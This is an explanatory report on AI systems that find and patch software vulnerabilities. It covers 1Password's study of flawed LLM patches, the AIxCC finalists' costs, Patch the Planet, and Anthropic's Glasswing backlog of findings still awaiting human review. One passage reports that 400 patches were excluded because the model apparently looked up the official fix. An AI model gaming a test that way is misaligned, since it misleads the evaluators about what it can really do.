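Keith Hoodlet and two colleagues at the password-manager company 1Password reached a gloomier result in August 2026, and called the AI-written patches FLAWED, for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes their test of ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities in software including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Each vulnerability needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team chose vulnerabilities less than two months old so that the models could not have memorised the fixes.

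The team generated 6,480 patches and excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route to an attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. The team had expected a success rate above 67%, but the results for the remaining 6,080 patches were much lower:

- 26.0% succeeded.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but wrongly changed what the program did.
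- 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

Most patches in the last group failed to close the flaw. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that 49.3% of all patches failed this way, while about 4.5% introduced a new vulnerability. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. For example, the models often protected the software library Spring AI by neutralising certain characters in the user's input. A sound fix would have replaced the unsafe component that interpreted the input, because an attacker might find another way to reach that component.

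The 26% figure doesn't represent AI patching in general, because the flaws were unusually complex and the researchers deliberately gave the models wrong information in some of the prompts. The success rate was 31% when the prompts contained only correct information and guidance, and 15% when they contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. These results support Brown's emphasis on good context, but also suggest good context isn't enough when a fix is spread across a program.

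The grading was also unreliable. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that draws on the full paper, the two models graded the patches themselves and agreed with human reviewers only 65.9% of the time. The official Linux fix used as the answer key also contained a counting error, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. The critique reports that 248 of the 783 Linux patches repeated the error and that the graders caught only 24 of them. The true success rate could therefore be below 26%.

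The study had no comparison group of human programmers, and the Linux maintainers' mistake shows that people also write faulty fixes. It also did not include the strongest models of the time, as CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* pointed out. Shen and colleagues tested one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it still failed on about two-fifths of their tasks.

### How far stronger tests help

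Comparing outputs catches many incorrect patches that ordinary tests miss. Without that check, the average score in Shen and colleagues' benchmark would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. They examined the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check, and all were wrong.

However, the check needs a correctly repaired version of the program, which nobody has when a flaw is new. A maintainer can compare the patched program with the unpatched one instead, but a correct patch may need to change the output. In mruby, for example, the correct fix also changes the results of some inputs that never caused a crash. Even with a repaired version, 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the flaw's cause in place.

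Fuzzing the patched program is more practical because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The contest team Shellphish fuzzed each patch for five minutes before submitting it, and all 11 of its counted patches were correct. But it submitted fewer than half as many patches as Buttercup, and Zhang and colleagues caution that its perfect accuracy may be partly due to the particular flaws it patched.

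Team Atlanta had some success asking a model to choose among patches from several agents. The chosen patches were nearly always at least as good overall as those of the best single agent, and three candidates were usually enough. Brown distrusts models that check their own work, but comparing several patches may be easier than judging one alone, because a patch that fixes the cause can stand out beside one that only blocks the crash.

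Anthropic's advice to 1Password was close to Brown's position. Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them instead of having a model inspect the code, and said experts should still do the final review.

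## What the work costs and what still needs people

Brown told OpenSSF that the version of Buttercup in the AIxCC final used about $40,000 of a roughly $130,000 budget and ran on many machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. His team then spent a month making a smaller version that runs on a laptop. He said this version could find and patch a vulnerability in a live demonstration with $100 of credit from an LLM provider.

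In the DARPA episode in September 2025, he said the price was "reasonable for virtually any organization to invest in". This fits both figures, since an organisation can scale Buttercup to its budget. But the $100 demonstration covered one flaw, so it is a poor guide to the cost of searching a large program thoroughly, and $40,000 is a lot for a project run by volunteers.

Both prices also leave out the cost of building the system. DARPA awarded Trail of Bits $1 million in March 2024 and later gave each finalist $2 million to prepare for the final.

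### The cost of each result

Trail of Bits published what the finalists spent during the final. These are the six that scored more than 100 points:

| Team | LLMs | Computing | Total | LLM share | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 | $73,900 | $103,300 | 28% | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 | $18,500 | $39,600 | 53% | $181 |
| Theori | $11,500 | $20,300 | $31,800 | 36% | $151 |
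| Fuzzing Brain | $12,200 | $63,200 | $75,400 | 16% | $490 |
| Shellphish | $2,900 | $54,900 | $57,800 | 5% | $425 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1,100 | $38,700 | $39,800 | 3% | $379 |

Trail of Bits spent $181 per point, which it called remarkably efficient. Theori spent less, and its agents had much more freedom than Buttercup's, so the figures don't show that Brown's design saves money. Buttercup's computing bill may also have been low partly because the system apparently stopped working after the third of seven phases.

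LLMs accounted for a larger share of Buttercup's spending than of any other finalist's. Brown, its designer, warns against relying on them too much, but his rule restricts which tasks a model gets, and a model can do a small task thousands of times.

Buttercup's total bill was $39,600, which is about $1,414 for each of the 28 vulnerabilities it found, or about $2,084 for each of its 19 successful patches. The two figures shouldn't be added together, because each already includes the whole bill.

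DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gave a far lower figure, an average of about $152 per competition task, mainly because of what counted as a task. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, defined a success as a PoV, a patch, an assessment of a static analysis report or a bundle linking them, so a team could have several successes with one flaw.

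That definition doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The seven teams spent $359,000, which at $152 per success would mean about 2,360 successes. But even if every team had proved, patched and bundled all 63 inserted flaws and all 25 previously unknown ones, and judged all 13 static analysis reports correctly, the total would have been only 1,939. DARPA therefore seems to have either counted repeated submissions for the same flaw or left out part of the bill. The teams spent $82,000 on LLMs alone, which at the same rate would mean about 540 successes, a more believable number.

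DARPA compared its $152 with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws. But a bounty usually pays for a flaw that nobody knew about, whereas the contest's organisers had planted most of its flaws, in software they had already prepared for fuzzing.

### What makes the bill grow

Projects in the final ranged from 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million, in the network analyser Wireshark. A larger program takes longer to index and gives a model more code to search. Each harness also needs its own seeds and fuzzing time, and Zhang and colleagues counted between one and 55 harnesses per project. Fuzzing can continue indefinitely, so somebody has to decide when another day of computing is no longer worth the money.

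Failed patches add time because Buttercup had to rebuild the program to test each patch. Building a project took between 16 seconds and just over eight minutes, so five attempts at the slowest project would take about 40 minutes for building alone.

Buttercup made more than 100,000 LLM requests, at an average of no more than about 21 cents each. The team avoided reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This uses more tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team believed that mid-priced models were good enough if engineers divided the problem well.

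Trent Brunson, Trail of Bits' director of research and development, told Cybersecurity Dive in 2026 that using Claude to look for vulnerabilities was like visiting "a fancy restaurant with no prices on the menu". He warned that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on tokens without realising it and get only uninformative bugs in return. Brunson gave no example of a company that had done this. The lower figure is only about a quarter more than Buttercup spent in the final, but Buttercup had a fixed budget, and its spending covered several projects.

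### What Brown objects to

Trail of Bits advertises Buttercup as a "fully autonomous system" for finding flaws and producing tested patches. In the OpenSSF interview, Brown encouraged companies to run it on their private code. He did not warn against autonomy in that interview or in the DARPA episode.

Brown objects to handing a model the whole job and expecting no mistakes, and Buttercup leaves the checking to automated tests. One could extend his argument to say that people have to do the checking wherever no reliable test exists, but he didn't say that in those interviews.

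### From the contest to real software

Buttercup could work alone in the contest partly because the organisers had supplied 301 harnesses for the scored challenges. Five other challenges had no harnesses, and the organisers didn't score them. A project without harnesses can't use Buttercup's method until a person or another program writes some. DARPA released a tool, SHERPA, for generating them.

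The organisers had also decided what counted as a vulnerability. Teams submitted their results to a scoring program, so they didn't have to convince a busy maintainer that a flaw mattered.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had to change their systems after the contest to find real flaws instead of ones written for a competition, produce reports that people could easily read, and accept a wider range of inputs.

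Medical devices required the biggest change. Their firmware, the software built into the device, usually comes as machine code without the source code. Machine code is harder for models to work with because it looks much less like ordinary language than source code does. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for this firmware. Brown said this work, done with the US Department of Health and Human Services, had fixed many vulnerabilities, and he credited strong partnerships with healthcare providers and their suppliers.

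DARPA awarded $830,000 for the 83 vulnerabilities that the finalists found in real software after the contest. That is $10,000 each, about seven times Buttercup's cost per vulnerability in the final. A prize doesn't measure what the work cost, but DARPA was paying for more than running a program, since it reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how they worked with the software's maintainers.

Some organisations didn't want the help. Theori's Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators thought their own security staff were sufficient and others were interested but couldn't get permission, and cheaper searches do little to solve either problem.

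### Patch the Planet

In June 2026, Trail of Bits and OpenAI launched Patch the Planet, in which security engineers use OpenAI's models to help open-source maintainers. Neither company's announcement mentions Brown.

According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the first week's work covered 19 projects, including curl, Python and the Go programming language, and found hundreds of bugs. The engineers submitted 64 code changes, and the maintainers had already accepted 37 of them. Some of the accepted changes added tests or made ordinary improvements rather than repairing vulnerabilities. The engineers also filed 51 public reports, 19 of which had led to a fix.

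In one case, the engineers asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find bugs that an attacker could exploit remotely in a heavily reviewed C library. To avoid wasting tokens on reading the source code, the model built a fuzzing lab in less than a day, with sanitizers, seeds and harnesses for about a dozen entry points. Trail of Bits estimated that a specialist would have needed two to three weeks.

The model chose the conventional tool that Brown recommends for this job, but it didn't need an engineer to divide the job up first. It also wrote the harnesses, whereas in AIxCC the organisers had supplied them. Trail of Bits said the model had no instructions on how to proceed. But OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes repeated runs in which engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts, so people still helped direct it.

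Another system started from published vulnerabilities and looked for similar mistakes in other code:

1. It extracted the pattern behind each old vulnerability.
2. It searched the target project for code that matched.
3. Judging agents removed duplicates and likely false positives.
4. Engineers checked the strongest candidates by hand.

The engineers reviewed every security finding before a maintainer saw it. They reproduced the evidence, compared the finding with the project's documentation and reassessed how serious it was. OpenAI said this was necessary because its models, though very capable, still "produce a high volume of false positives".

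Trail of Bits concluded that finding bugs was now "the easy part". Most of the expense comes afterwards, when engineers confirm a bug, judge its severity, write a patch the maintainer will accept and arrange when to disclose the bug.

Neither announcement gives the cost of the models or the engineers' time, so the cost per fix can't be compared with Buttercup's. The labour cost must have been substantial, since Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers.

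### More bugs than people can check

Dan Guido, who founded and runs Trail of Bits, described the same shift across his company's work in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-Native (so far)* (2026). He said the number of bugs found on some engagements had risen from 15 to 200 a week. If each bug takes an hour to check, the weekly checking has grown from about two days' work for one person to a full week's work for five. Guido thinks the bottleneck is now judging which bugs matter. Many of the bugs he counted may not be vulnerabilities.

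Anthropic has run into this limit on a much larger scale. Its Project Glasswing has used Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in important software since April 2026. In October, the company said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

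Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 217 findings in Anthropic's public ledger that had been fixed by 2 November. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, but the ledger recorded no fix for them (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Nearly all the other entries were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

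On its own dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported to maintainers, or about 12%, compared with about 4% on Garrity's count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German AI website, traced the difference to how each defines a fix. Garrity counted only the findings that the ledger marks as "fixed", whereas Anthropic counts every flaw for which it knows the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered its report. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have repaired.

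Even so, maintainers received reports much faster than they fixed flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the ledger gained 4,613 entries between 8 September and 2 November but only 15 fixes. Garrity called the overall results "a staggering failure". That judgment seems premature, since almost two-thirds of the entries were less than two months old and patches take time. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its products in the article.

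Some confirmed flaws hadn't reached maintainers. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but the company had passed on only 1,862 after this check. It blamed limited capacity, although some of the confirmed findings were duplicates. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Skipping the check gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to do the checking.

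Curl's maintainers responded to what they called an "avalanche" of reports by changing their rules. According to KIberblick, since 26 October they have accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, while they handle serious vulnerabilities privately.

KIberblick runs its own AI search for vulnerabilities. Rather than reporting findings in bulk, it checks each one and attaches a reproducible demonstration before contacting a maintainer. It says it has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and that 80% have been fixed. These figures are self-reported by a small project, and its bugs may have been easier to fix than Anthropic's. Still, the fix rate is consistent with the idea that proof makes a report easier to act on. KIberblick admits that the checking limits how much it can report.

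### Whether models can take over the checking

The need for people to check findings may be only a temporary limit. Anthropic says LLMs found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. If models keep getting better and cheaper, companies could pay for several independent checks of every finding.

Patch the Planet already uses judging agents for part of this work. Trail of Bits found that identifying duplicates was the easiest part to automate, since even simple AI tools are good at comparing a new report with existing ones. Identifying false positives and rating severity were harder. Without guidance, models rated everything as critical. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

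Models produced dramatically fewer false positives when the engineers gave them the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects. Maintainers could therefore reduce the human work, though not eliminate it, by writing down once what their software is meant to guarantee and which attacks it should resist, instead of explaining this in reply to each bad report.

A judging agent that makes mistakes can still save people a lot of time. Suppose a model reports 1,000 possible vulnerabilities, of which 200 are real, and the agent correctly classifies 90% of the real ones and 90% of the false ones. It keeps 180 real vulnerabilities and 80 false ones. People then have to check 260 reports instead of 1,000, but they never see 20 of the real vulnerabilities. A company might accept that for minor bugs but not for flaws that could let an attacker take over a server.

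The companies with the strongest models still pay people to check the results. In November 2026, Anthropic was using six outside security firms, yet it called human review "the rate limiting step". CyberGym scores don't show whether models could replace those firms, because finding a flaw is a different task from deciding how much it matters to a particular project.

Some of the remaining work is getting many organisations to act at the right time. Wiz and the security firm Calif each found a critical flaw in PHP, and Calif found its flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol as part of Patch the Planet. The response took about two months, according to the October update to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. PHP's maintainers led work on the fixes and the release, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the details became public.
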